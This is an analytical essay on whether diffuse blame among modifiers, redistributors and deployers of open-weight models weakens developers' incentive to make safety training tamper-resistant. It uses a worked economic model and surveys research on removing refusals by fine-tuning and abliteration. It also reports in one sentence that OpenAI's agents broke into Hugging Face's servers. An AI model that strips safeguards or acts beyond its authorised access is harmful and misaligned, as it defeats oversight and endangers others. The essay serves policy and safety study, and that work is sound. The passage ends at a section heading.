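# Does diffuse blame weaken the incentive to make open-weight safety training tamper-resistant?

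## Open-weight models, refusal training and tamper resistance

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight. Anthropic's Claude is closed, meaning that its weights stay on servers the company controls and customers use the model over the internet. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. The framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

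Open release lets researchers examine a model's internals, organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of neglected languages adapt a model that its developer never tuned for them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from autumn 2026, reports another use. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

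### What a download leaves behind

A company that hosts its own model can use classifiers to screen what users type and what the model returns. It can also check who holds an account and watch for patterns of abuse. It can ban offenders, as Anthropic did with accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. These protections run on the company's infrastructure, outside the weights. When someone downloads the weights and runs them on a private machine, the company has no account to suspend and no log to read. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but the user can switch it off.

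Developers also cannot recall open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was drawing over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. It could publish a corrected version, but users could keep running the copies they already had.

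Tse and colleagues conclude that once a developer publishes a model's weights, its only remaining safeguards are those it trained into them. Concordia AI's earlier framework for frontier models in general relied, for its middle band of risk, on customer checks, restrictions on what passes through the hosted interface, and oversight of deployment, all of which an open release removes. The residual risk therefore depends largely on whether the safeguards in the weights survive further training by someone else.

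### The parties between a release and a harm

The original developer trains the model and publishes the official checkpoint, the version of the weights that carries its name. Modifiers alter that checkpoint to produce modified copies. Redistributors compress these copies to fit on consumer hardware. Hosting sites store the files, deployers build them into products, and users type the requests. One company can fill several of these roles.

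10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a case involving most of them. Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, commissioned work to remove the refusals from a model made by the French company Mistral AI.

| Party | What it does | In the Venice.ai case |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Trains the model and publishes the official checkpoint | Mistral AI |
| Modifier | Alters the checkpoint | An outside developer working on commission |
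| Redistributor | Repackages the modified copy | Community accounts, which published 73 repackaged versions |
| Hosting site | Stores and serves the files | Hugging Face |
| Deployer | Builds the model into a product | Venice.ai, and the makers of 77 code projects that use its service or this model |
| User | Sends the requests | Customers of those products |

10a Labs found at least 1,055 modifiers and at least 1,011 redistributors on Hugging Face. Only 24% of the modifiers also redistributed, and 10a Labs saw no explicit coordination between the two groups. Redistributors make a modified copy hard to withdraw, because if Hugging Face deletes the modifier's original, repackaged versions remain under other accounts and on other sites.

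This division of labour also means that the final user in the chain needs no technical skill. Tse and colleagues sort downstream actors by resources, from ordinary users who never touch the weights, through skilled developers and professional teams, to groups with resources comparable to those of the model's original developer. Modifying the largest models takes serious computing power and expertise, but one capable team can remove a model's safety training and publish the result, which an ordinary user then needs only to download. Casper and colleagues add that such chains often cross jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable when something goes wrong.

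### Refusal training and its removal

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. Refusal training then teaches it to decline harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model on those ratings. In adversarial training, the developer writes attacks meant to draw out harmful answers and trains the model to refuse them.

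Anyone who holds the weights can undo refusal training in two general ways. The first is fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a small set of new examples. Only a handful of harmful examples can suppress refusals, and a company that fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safety behaviour by accident. The second is abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the model's tendency to refuse, without retraining. Until late 2025 this required working knowledge of a model's internals, but tools have since automated most of the process.

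*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers an explanation for why refusal can be removed with little effect on a model's other abilities. Its experiments impaired a model's ability to write harmful answers while leaving its refusals intact, then did the reverse. Refusal depended on a short run of consecutive layers, while generating harmful text depended on a much wider range of them. On this account, safety training blocks the use of abilities that it leaves unchanged. Refusals that hold in the official checkpoint but disappear after easy modification are surface refusals.

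### Declining and not knowing

A safeguard can act on a model's propensity (what it tends to do when asked) or its capability (what it is able to do). Refusal training acts on propensity, so a refusal-trained model may still hold the information a user wants, and someone who removes the refusals can recover it.

The leading attempt to limit a model's capabilities is pretraining data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. Someone can still strip the refusals from such a model, but the resulting assistant will be willing to help without having the relevant knowledge. To restore that knowledge, they have to find suitable training material and train the model on it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the ideal, which is that restoring a suppressed ability should take about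 as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of models' training data and compared their findings with other groups' attempts to filter out toxic text. To reconcile the mixed results, they hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts that appear in a small share of documents, but fails for broad tendencies such as rudeness or eagerness to comply, which a model can pick up from almost any text. They also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance by a search tool.

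Removing a capability from a model can also make it less useful to legitimate customers, whereas using refusal training to remove its willingness to help with a crime does not. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding skill, which makes a model commercially valuable to programmers but also helps attackers. A developer that filters broadly enough to remove what helps attackers may lose some of that commercial value.

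### How researchers measure tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the amount of effort it takes someone who has a model's weights to undo a safeguard. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can defeat any model's safeguards, and that developers can therefore only hope to make the work burdensome enough. Researchers measure the effort in training steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights on a batch of examples), tokens of training text, computing power or money.

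A tampering evaluation measures tamper resistance by running a safety test on a copy of the model whose safeguards the tester has deliberately tried to remove. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common toolkit for these evaluations, *TamperBench*. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched for the variant of the attack that made the model most harmful, scoring its answers to harmful prompts from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied. They discarded any variant that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%, a limit that matters because a crude attack can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help anyone. For each of the 21 open-weight models in the study, including five with added defences, at least one attack within that limit pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74. The main experiments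 covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, well below the largest open releases, though the team also ran some tests at 32 and 70 billion.

Even a model that withstands many steps of a tampering attack may present only a low barrier. O'Brien and colleagues observe that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more at very little extra cost, and Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps could take minutes of work and tens of dollars. But data may be harder to obtain than the means to run those steps. One comparatively harmless set of biology training texts and test questions cost over $200,000 to build, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how much difficulty this adds in practice.

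Some newer work reports tamper resistance by comparing models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) counts how many more tokens of fine-tuning one safeguarded model needs than another to reach the same level of knowledge. A developer also cannot infer resistance from the training recipe alone, since *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that taking information out of the training data does not by itself prove that a model will be hard to retrain.

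### How many modified copies exist

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story published by WXXI News, reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. By autumn 2026, CBS News found more than 8,000 results there in a search for "abliterated". Both figures depend on uploaders' own labels, so they miss models modified by other means or described in other words.

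10a Labs searched more widely, using many terms in several languages and a language model to sort the results. It identified 3,471 original refusal-stripped models and 8,164 repackaged versions of them from January 2024 to early March 2026. Output rose from roughly 89 originals a month to roughly 338 after an automated abliteration tool appeared in November 2025. The counts are of repositories, some of which may be duplicates, and nobody checked the language model's sorting against human judgement. The earlier *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site. The studies' totals differ because they count different things, but all the studies that track the numbers over time show a clear rise.

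None of these counts measures use, since a modified copy may sit untouched, or thousands of people may run it offline where no one can observe them. Downloads are a little closer to a measure of use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 per model, but the tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million, so a few popular models raise the average well above what is typical. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that build on refusal-stripped models, and classed 411 of them as malicious by design. These projects are evidence that people intend to use the models, and for what, but they don't show how many people run the software or whether anyone came to harm. NPR's evidence of actual use was anecdotal.

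Only the original developer decides what goes into pretraining and how much effort goes into making safeguards last. It would bear the cost of that effort, but most of the benefit would go to people it never deals with. When a modified copy causes harm, the modifier, the host, the deployer and the user all come between the developer and that harm, so responsibility is spread over many parties and each bears only part of it. This is diffuse blame. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, already judge that AI developers in general bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. For open-weight models, the question is whether diffuse blame lowers what developers spend on safeguards that survive modification, and by how much.

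## The argument that diffuse blame rewards surface refusals

The case that diffuse blame does lower this spending has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer's reputation depends mainly on how its official checkpoint behaves. When a modified copy causes harm, the other parties in the chain take much of the blame.
2. Outsiders can easily see whether the official checkpoint refuses harmful requests. They cannot easily see how much tamper resistance it has.
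3. Tamper resistance costs the developer money, and it can make the model less useful or harder to adapt.
4. A developer that wants to protect its reputation at the lowest cost will therefore spend on refusals in the official checkpoint and spend little or nothing on making its safeguards last.

A developer can reason this way without meaning to deceive anyone. Refusals in the official checkpoint also do some good because, as Bengio and colleagues note, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. The argument is only that developers have good reason to train models to refuse and much less reason to make those refusals hard to remove.

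### What the premises assume

The premise about blame rests on a common view of responsibility. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on open-weight AI, argues that people should answer for the choices they controlled. On this view, the company that trains and releases a model answers for those decisions, the company that builds a product answers for what it lets the model do, and a user who deliberately misuses the model answers for the misuse. If the public reasons this way, it will blame the original developer for only part of the harm that a modified copy causes. The essay also complains that much of the debate treats the decision to release a model as the only one that counts. People who see it that way will put most of the blame on the developer, so the premise depends on which view journalists, customers and courts take.

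Some harms may bring the developer no blame because nobody can connect them to its model. Tse and colleagues point out that a company hosting its own model can watermark its output, but someone running a model privately can leave out or remove the watermarks, which makes incidents harder to trace. The developer's expected share of blame is the chance that people trace the harm to its model multiplied by the share they then assign to it. If people trace half of all harms and assign the developer a fifth of the blame for those, its expected share is a tenth.

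The premise about visibility needs a qualification, because open weights let outsiders run any test, including tampering evaluations. But these evaluations take computing power and expertise, whereas anyone can type a harmful request and read the reply. Developers' own documents don't fill the gap. Casper and colleagues found that model cards, which developers publish alongside their models, often leave out how much training data the developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering took. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise says that the details and effectiveness of developers' current filtering methods are not publicly known.

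The premise about cost is the most open to dispute. Making a model tamper-resistant takes staff time and computing power, and a safeguard against harmful fine-tuning might also hinder customers who fine-tune the model for ordinary purposes. But UK AISI reports that, in joint research with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, data filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times better than defences added after training, without significantly reducing performance.

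Refusal training also benefits companies in ways that have little to do with preventing misuse. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training on human feedback protects a company's reputation by making its chatbot less likely to offend users, and it also makes the chatbot more helpful. Of the 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, 31 concerned better ways of using human feedback and only 2 concerned unlearning, which means deliberately making a model less capable at some dangerous tasks. This fits the argument only loosely, because the three companies were selling access to closed models, for which tamper resistance matters less, and the count excludes any research they didn't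 publish.

### A worked example

A small model shows how the premises combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of them estimates a real company's costs.

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model. It chooses s, the quality of the refusals in the official checkpoint, and t, the model's tamper resistance. Each runs from 0 (no protection) to 1 (complete protection). If the developer publishes the weights, its payoff is:

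V − Dₒ(1 − s) − aDₘ(1 − t) − kt − cₛs²/2 − cₜt²/2

If it keeps the weights closed, its payoff is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

- V is what the developer gains by publishing the weights instead of keeping them closed.
- Dₒ is the damage it would suffer if the official checkpoint had no refusals.
- Dₘ is the damage it would suffer from modified copies if the model had no tamper resistance and the developer took all the blame.
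- a is the share of blame for modified copies that actually reaches the developer.
- k is the flexibility that the developer or its customers lose as tamper resistance rises.
- cₛ and cₜ set the cost of building refusals and tamper resistance. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the one before.

The developer improves its refusals until the next small improvement costs as much as the damage it prevents, which happens at s = Dₒ/cₛ. Each unit of tamper resistance saves the developer aDₘ in blame but reduces flexibility by k, on top of the cost of building it. The developer therefore stops at t = (aDₘ − k)/cₜ, or at zero if that number is negative. Because the share of blame, a, appears only in the formula for tamper resistance, a developer that escapes all blame for modified copies will build refusals as good as those of a developer that takes all of it.

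Let V = 30, Dₒ = 10, cₛ = 20, Dₘ = 40, k = 4 and cₜ = 100. Refusal quality is then 0.5 in every case. The refusals cost 2.5 to build and leave 5 of damage from the official checkpoint, so the developer bears 7.5 in losses whatever happens to modified copies. The rest of its losses depend on its share of the blame.

| Developer's share of blame (a) | Tamper resistance (t) | Total cost | Payoff from publishing | Choice |
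|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 11.5 | 18.5 | Publishes |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 26.2 | 3.8 | Publishes |
| 1 | 0.36 | 41.0 | −11.0 | Keeps the weights closed |

In this example, modified copies can do four times as much damage as the official checkpoint, yet a developer that takes a tenth or less of the blame spends nothing on preventing it. At a tenth, adding a unit of tamper resistance would reduce the developer's blame by 4 and its benefit from flexibility by 4, even before development costs.

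At the other extreme, a developer that bears full blame withholds the weights. If it had to publish, it would choose a tamper resistance of 0.36, but its costs would still exceed the 30 it gains from publishing. This holds even if a closed release would also cost the developer the official checkpoint's 7.5, because modified copies would still add 33.5 to the cost of opening the weights.

With these numbers, the developer stops publishing once its share of the blame passes about 0.62. Its tamper resistance at that point would be about 0.21, the highest of any model it would publish. If its gain from openness, V, were raised to 50, it would publish even under full blame, with a tamper resistance of 0.36.

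The cost of building tamper resistance matters as much as the blame. If cₜ is 1,000 instead of 100, full blame would raise tamper resistance to only 0.036, and the developer would stop publishing the weights before that, at a blame share of about 0.57, with tamper resistance still below 0.02. At that cost, making the developer bear more of the blame mostly changes whether it publishes the weights and hardly changes how well it protects them. Anyone who wants both open weights and lasting safeguards therefore has reason to want cheaper safeguards.

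The example treats the developer's share of blame as a known number. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* says that legislators, agencies and courts disagree about what counts as reasonable care. It lists open developers' more diffuse responsibility for downstream use among the reasons that the law puts them at a disadvantage. On this view, diffuse responsibility makes a developer's share of blame uncertain, but not necessarily small. A developer that cannot tell whether it will bear a tenth of the blame or all of it might plan for something in between. If it strongly dislikes risk, it might plan for the worst and keep its weights closed.

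### Rewarding the task that people can measure

In the worked example, spending on refusals doesn't reduce spending on tamper resistance. The developer neglects tamper resistance only because it isn't worth the cost. A result from the economics of employment supports the stronger claim that rewards for refusals can pull effort away from tamper resistance.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied how an employer should pay a worker when the employer can measure only some of the worker's tasks. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right, and that a fixed salary can be the best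 contract even when part of the work can be measured well.

Their formula for two tasks shows when this happens. Suppose the employer can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. The best reward for teaching basic skills starts from their value to the employer and subtracts an amount that depends on the value of higher-order thinking and on how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time, the subtraction can eliminate the reward. If effort on one task doesn't make the other harder or easier, the subtraction is zero. If the tasks help each other, the employer should reward basic skills more strongly, because the teacher will then do more of both.

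The same condition applies to refusals and tamper resistance. They compete if they draw on the same engineers, computing budget and weeks before a release date. Adding a cost of 10 × s × t to the worked example represents this competition, because work on either safeguard then makes the other more expensive. When the developer bears half the blame, the added cost lowers tamper resistance from 0.16 to about 0.12. If outsiders then become stricter about the official checkpoint, so that Dₒ rises from 10 to 16, refusal quality rises from 0.44 to 0.76 and tamper resistance falls again, to about 0.08. Without the added cost, stricter outsiders would not affect tamper resistance. The competition also raises the share of blame that the developer must bear before it builds any tamper resistance, from 0.1 to 0.225.

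It is uncertain how strongly refusal training and tamper resistance compete in practice. A developer filters its data before pretraining and trains refusals afterwards, possibly with different staff, so the two may share few resources apart from a budget. They might also help each other, since identifying dangerous material for a filter could help a developer decide what its model should refuse. Pressure for better refusals would then encourage tamper resistance.

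The theory also assumes an employer who designs one pay scheme covering every task. AI developers instead face customers, journalists and officials who each react to what they notice, and none of them has to balance the developer's incentives across tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's usual remedy, a weaker reward for the measured task, fits poorly because weaker pressure for refusals would make the official checkpoint less safe for people who use it as published. They also observe that factories that pay piece rates often monitor quality carefully. The equivalent here would be to make tamper resistance easier to measure, for instance by publishing the results of tampering evaluations.

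Their model allows for people who do some unrewarded work, up to a limit, because they like it or think it worthwhile. Some developers may protect their models for similar reasons. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the values of a company's staff and leaders could lead it to do more safety research than its incentives would suggest. They left values out of their analysis because it was unclear how values would affect the choice between research areas, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow.

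### Quality that buyers cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) helps explain why a developer that builds a well-protected model may get no credit for it. In the markets it describes, buyers judge a product by the average quality of everything on sale. A seller who improves one product raises that average slightly, and most of the benefit goes to the other sellers, so each seller has a reason to offer poor quality.

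His main example is the used-car market. The owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. Owners of good cars cannot get what their cars are worth, so many keep them off the market, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale.

Akerlof used a numerical example to show that this can stop all trade. Suppose the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If the price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

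Suppose a business wants an open-weight model whose safeguards will survive modification and finds two on offer. Both refuse the same harmful requests in the business's tests, but one developer has spent heavily on tamper resistance and the other has spent nothing. If the business cannot tell the models apart, the developer that invested in tamper resistance gains no advantage over its rival. Tamper resistance might improve the reputation of open-weight models in general, but developers who had spent nothing on it would benefit too.

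The comparison with used cars fails in two respects. First, a car's owner knows its faults, whereas a developer that has never run a tampering evaluation may not know how well its safeguards would hold. Akerlof found that trade continues when buyers and sellers are equally uninformed, because the price settles at expected quality. Shared ignorance about open-weight models would therefore keep the market working but give no developer a reason to improve. Second, the buyer of a lemon is stuck with its faults, whereas someone who downloads a poorly protected model may be pleased that its safeguards come off easily. Akerlof's argument therefore applies to people who want lasting safeguards, such as cautious businesses, investors and governments, but not to everyone who downloads a model.

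Akerlof also described institutions that counteract the problem. Sellers offer guarantees, which move the risk from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying from the company again. Licensing certifies that a doctor or a barber has reached a certain standard. An independent tampering evaluation could similarly certify an open-weight model. A guarantee would be harder to offer because it would cover copies that strangers had altered. A brand name would work only if people held the original developer responsible for what modified copies did, and under the premise of diffuse blame they largely do not.

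### When a provider charges for access

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. His theoretical model uses no data from real companies. In it, a single provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which use it in their own products. His example is travel agencies that each add a chatbot to their customer service. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider suffers no direct loss. This corresponds to setting the developer's share of blame to zero in the worked example. Tsoy defends this assumption by arguing that the provider doesn't fully control how firms train and deploy the model after buying access.

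The companies make their decisions in four stages. First, the provider decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the provider. Next, each firm decides how much further safety training to do on its own data. Finally, the firms compete for customers. Every company tries to maximise its profit and takes the later stages into account. More safety training reduces accidents, but by less and less. The provider's training helps every firm, but it helps each firm less than the same amount of training on that firm's own data.

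Although the provider never pays for accidents, it still has a reason to prevent them. A safer model saves each firm money, so access to it is worth more and the provider can negotiate a higher fee. It collects that extra fee from every customer, so with enough customers it may do so much safety training that the firms do none of their own. The firms cut back as the provider does more, but never by enough to lower the combined level.

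The incentive is weaker than it could be because the provider pays the whole cost of its safety training but receives only part of the benefit. It splits the gain from the model with each firm according to their bargaining power. Suppose the provider and each firm have equal bargaining power, firms pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training themselves, and the effect of the provider's training grows with the square root of the amount of data. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider will use about a quarter as much safety data as would maximise the whole industry's profits. The firms would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but each firm negotiates separately, after the provider has chosen its spending.

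Competition between the firms works against underinvestment. Each wants to be safer than its rivals, so together they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, and they may also pay more for a safer model. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest. He also finds that the provider spends more on safety when firms pay a flat subscription than when they pay per unit of text, because per-unit charges raise the firms' costs and lead them to use the model less.

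In an appendix, Tsoy considers two cases where the provider is also liable for accidents, both with fees charged by the unit of text. In one, the law creates liability that did not exist before. Accidents then cost the provider more, which makes preventing them more worthwhile, but the business is also less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest in it. Safety spending rises if training could prevent most of the newly penalised accidents, but it can fall if most would happen however well the provider trained the model.

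In the other case, the total liability stays the same and the law moves part of it from the firms to the provider. Safety spending and profits do not change. The provider raises its fees to cover its added liability, and the firms can afford the higher fees because their own liability has fallen by the same amount. Diffuse blame would then do no harm by itself, as long as the companies pay one another and can negotiate, because the way they divide responsibility would affect only their fees.

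Tsoy limits these results to everyday errors whose frequency falls predictably with more training data. He excludes catastrophic risks, which include the harms for which tamper resistance matters most, such as help with biological weapons. He also treats the competing firms as identical and assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, so his analysis does not account for the flexibility a model may lose when it is made tamper-resistant.

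### When the weights are free

Tsoy's results depend on fees, but most open-weight developers charge nothing for a download. He briefly considers open-weight models as an alternative for firms that would otherwise pay the provider. Their availability forces the provider to lower its fees but does not change how much it spends on safety. A firm that builds on an open-weight model gets no benefit from the paid provider's safety training, so the combined safety training behind its product is generally lower. Tsoy gives the open-weight model a baseline level of safety and does not model the decisions of the company that published it.

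His equations nevertheless allow an inference about that company. In them, a provider's profit is its fees minus the cost of running the model for its customers and its spending on safety. A developer that gives its weights away receives no fees, and its users pay to run the model themselves. Only the spending on safety remains, so the most profitable choice is to spend nothing beyond the baseline. The developer can't earn the higher fee that rewards a careful provider, and the equations include no other reward for safety.

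Real developers earn money from open release in other ways, such as selling a hosted version of the same model. The worked example includes these gains in V. Good refusals can increase them, because potential customers try the official checkpoint and notice how it behaves. Tamper resistance will increase them only if customers can recognise it and care about it. Some might, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and a business that customises a model would have reason to prefer one that kept them. Developers would then gain from safeguards that survive ordinary customisation, which is an easier standard than surviving a deliberate attack.

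In Tsoy's model, when companies pay for access, the division of a given liability between them makes no difference to safety, because the provider can recover its share through its fees. A developer that gives its weights away can't do this, so it has to bear whatever share it receives. It can reduce the expected cost by making its model harder to misuse, or avoid it in future by keeping its weights closed. When weights are free, the division of liability can therefore determine whether the developer has any financial reason to protect them.

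This matters more because someone harmed by a criminal using a modified copy may never have dealt with any company in the chain. A travel agency's customers, by contrast, can complain or take their business elsewhere, which gives the agency a reason to want a safe chatbot. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) compares accidents that harm non-customers to pollution, where liability plays a critical part in making companies bear costs that would otherwise fall on the public. It also predicts that competition will reduce upfront safety spending that stays about the same however much a company sells, because each competitor sells less and gains less from the spending. Data filtering fits this description, since the developer pays for it before pretraining and the cost does not depend on how many people download the model. The paper describes the economic literature on this point as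 thin, so it offers only weak support for the idea that competition among open-weight developers makes the problem worse.

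## Three replies to the argument

Some critics of the argument say the original developer already bears enough blame to make it protect its models. Others say blame doesn't matter, because no developer knows how to build a safeguard that lasts. A third group agrees that the blame falls on modifiers and users, and thinks it should.

### The original developer already answers for its model

Modifiers can work under anonymous account names and users can run a model unobserved, but the original developer has a public name, investors and a government that can question it. It alone decides whether to publish the weights. It makes that decision before any modified copy exists and cannot undo it, so it has good reason to consider beforehand what modifiers could do.

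Some developers have acted as if they expect blame for what modified copies of their models do. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety testing, fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks, and published the weights after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than other existing models. A company that expected no blame for modified copies would have had little reason to do this fine-tuning.

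Baptista and Chen of Reuters report a similar delay in China. Z.AI said it would publish its GLM-5.3 model in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards, and would offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner has a connection to Z.AI, since Concordia AI wrote its open-weight framework with the company. In that framework, Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set more cautious limits on dangerous capabilities before an open release than before a closed one.

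Outsiders also judge developers by name. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American reference models. Some investors treat good results as a selling point. *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), presents the safety evaluations Black Forest Labs published for its image models as proof that openness and responsibility can coexist.

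Developers may also fear a ban. Özcan and colleagues warn that one serious misuse could end openness altogether. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that governments will outlaw open weights soon after criminals use them to cause serious damage. An open-weight developer would lose its business under a ban no matter who had modified the model. But a ban would hit careful and careless developers alike, so a developer that protects its own model would pay the full cost of doing so and share the benefit with its rivals. The sellers in Akerlof's model face the same problem because buyers judge them all by average quality.

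All of this challenges the argument's first premise, that other parties take much of the blame for modified copies. But the challenge succeeds only if outsiders hold the developer responsible for those copies specifically. CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. A developer that wants a better score on such a test will improve its official checkpoint. In the worked example, such a test raises Dₒ, the damage from an official checkpoint without refusals, but leaves the developer's share of blame for modified copies unchanged.

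OpenAI did test a modified copy of gpt-oss, but it judged the model by whether it added much to the danger from models already available. Özcan and colleagues call this standard, which OpenAI applied without external oversight, a moving target. Each release by a rival makes the next one easier to justify. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also finds significant disparities in safety practices between developers and between jurisdictions.

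Settling the matter would require knowing whether any original developer has lost money, customers or permission to release a model because of what a modified copy did. Evidence that a developer rebuilt a model after a bad result in a tampering evaluation would be nearly as useful. A short release delay is weaker evidence, because two weeks is enough time for more testing and refusal training but probably not for filtering the pretraining data and retraining a large model from scratch.

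### No developer knows how to build a safeguard that lasts

Even if a court made the original developer pay for every harm that modified copies caused, the developer would still need to know what to build. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless".

Casper and colleagues provide the technical basis for this reply. To make models resist tampering, researchers have tried removing parts of a model, adding noise to its internal signals, and training it while simulated attackers tamper with it. Independent testers have generally undone such defences within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Designers usually train a model against a narrow range of attacks, so a modifier can try a different one. Casper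 and colleagues think there may be fundamental limits to what training after pretraining can remove. They also say it is unclear whether anyone can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse.

Modifiers have advantages that remain however much the developer spends. The developer cannot change its defence after it publishes the weights. Modifiers can then attack that defence for as long as they like, on their own machines, and learn from one another's failures. Only one of them has to succeed and publish the result.

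This reply denies the third premise, which assumes that a developer could make its safety training tamper-resistant by spending enough. If no method can do this, developers make surface refusals because they can't make any other kind, and diffuse blame explains little. Blame also hardly affects tamper resistance in the worked example once cₜ is very high.

The reply is persuasive about determined modifiers, but safeguards can be useful even if they don't stop those people. Someone who publishes an abliterated model usually wants an assistant that doesn't refuse requests, and has no obvious reason to teach it about biological weapons. If the developer had filtered that subject out of the pretraining data, thousands of refusal-free copies could circulate and still contain little information about it.

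Technical progress also depends partly on incentives, because someone has to fund the research. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that critics have faulted existing methods for weakening useful capabilities or being easy to circumvent, but they think it is far too early to dismiss these methods and call for more investment. Casper and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistance training might work better if developers ran it for much longer or during pretraining. Few groups besides the original developers can try that on a large model.

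A cheap technique would not be enough either. In the worked example, a developer that bears a tenth of the blame builds no tamper resistance, however low cₜ falls. It needs both a larger share of the blame and a cheap enough technique before it builds any.

One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether existing methods can make tampering much harder without unacceptable drawbacks. If they can and developers don't use them, weak incentives are the better explanation. If developers with strong reasons to protect their models try the best available methods and fail, the better explanation is that current techniques are inadequate. Pretraining data filtering is the obvious case to examine, given the results that UK AISI and its partners reported.

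### Responsibility belongs with whoever modifies or deploys

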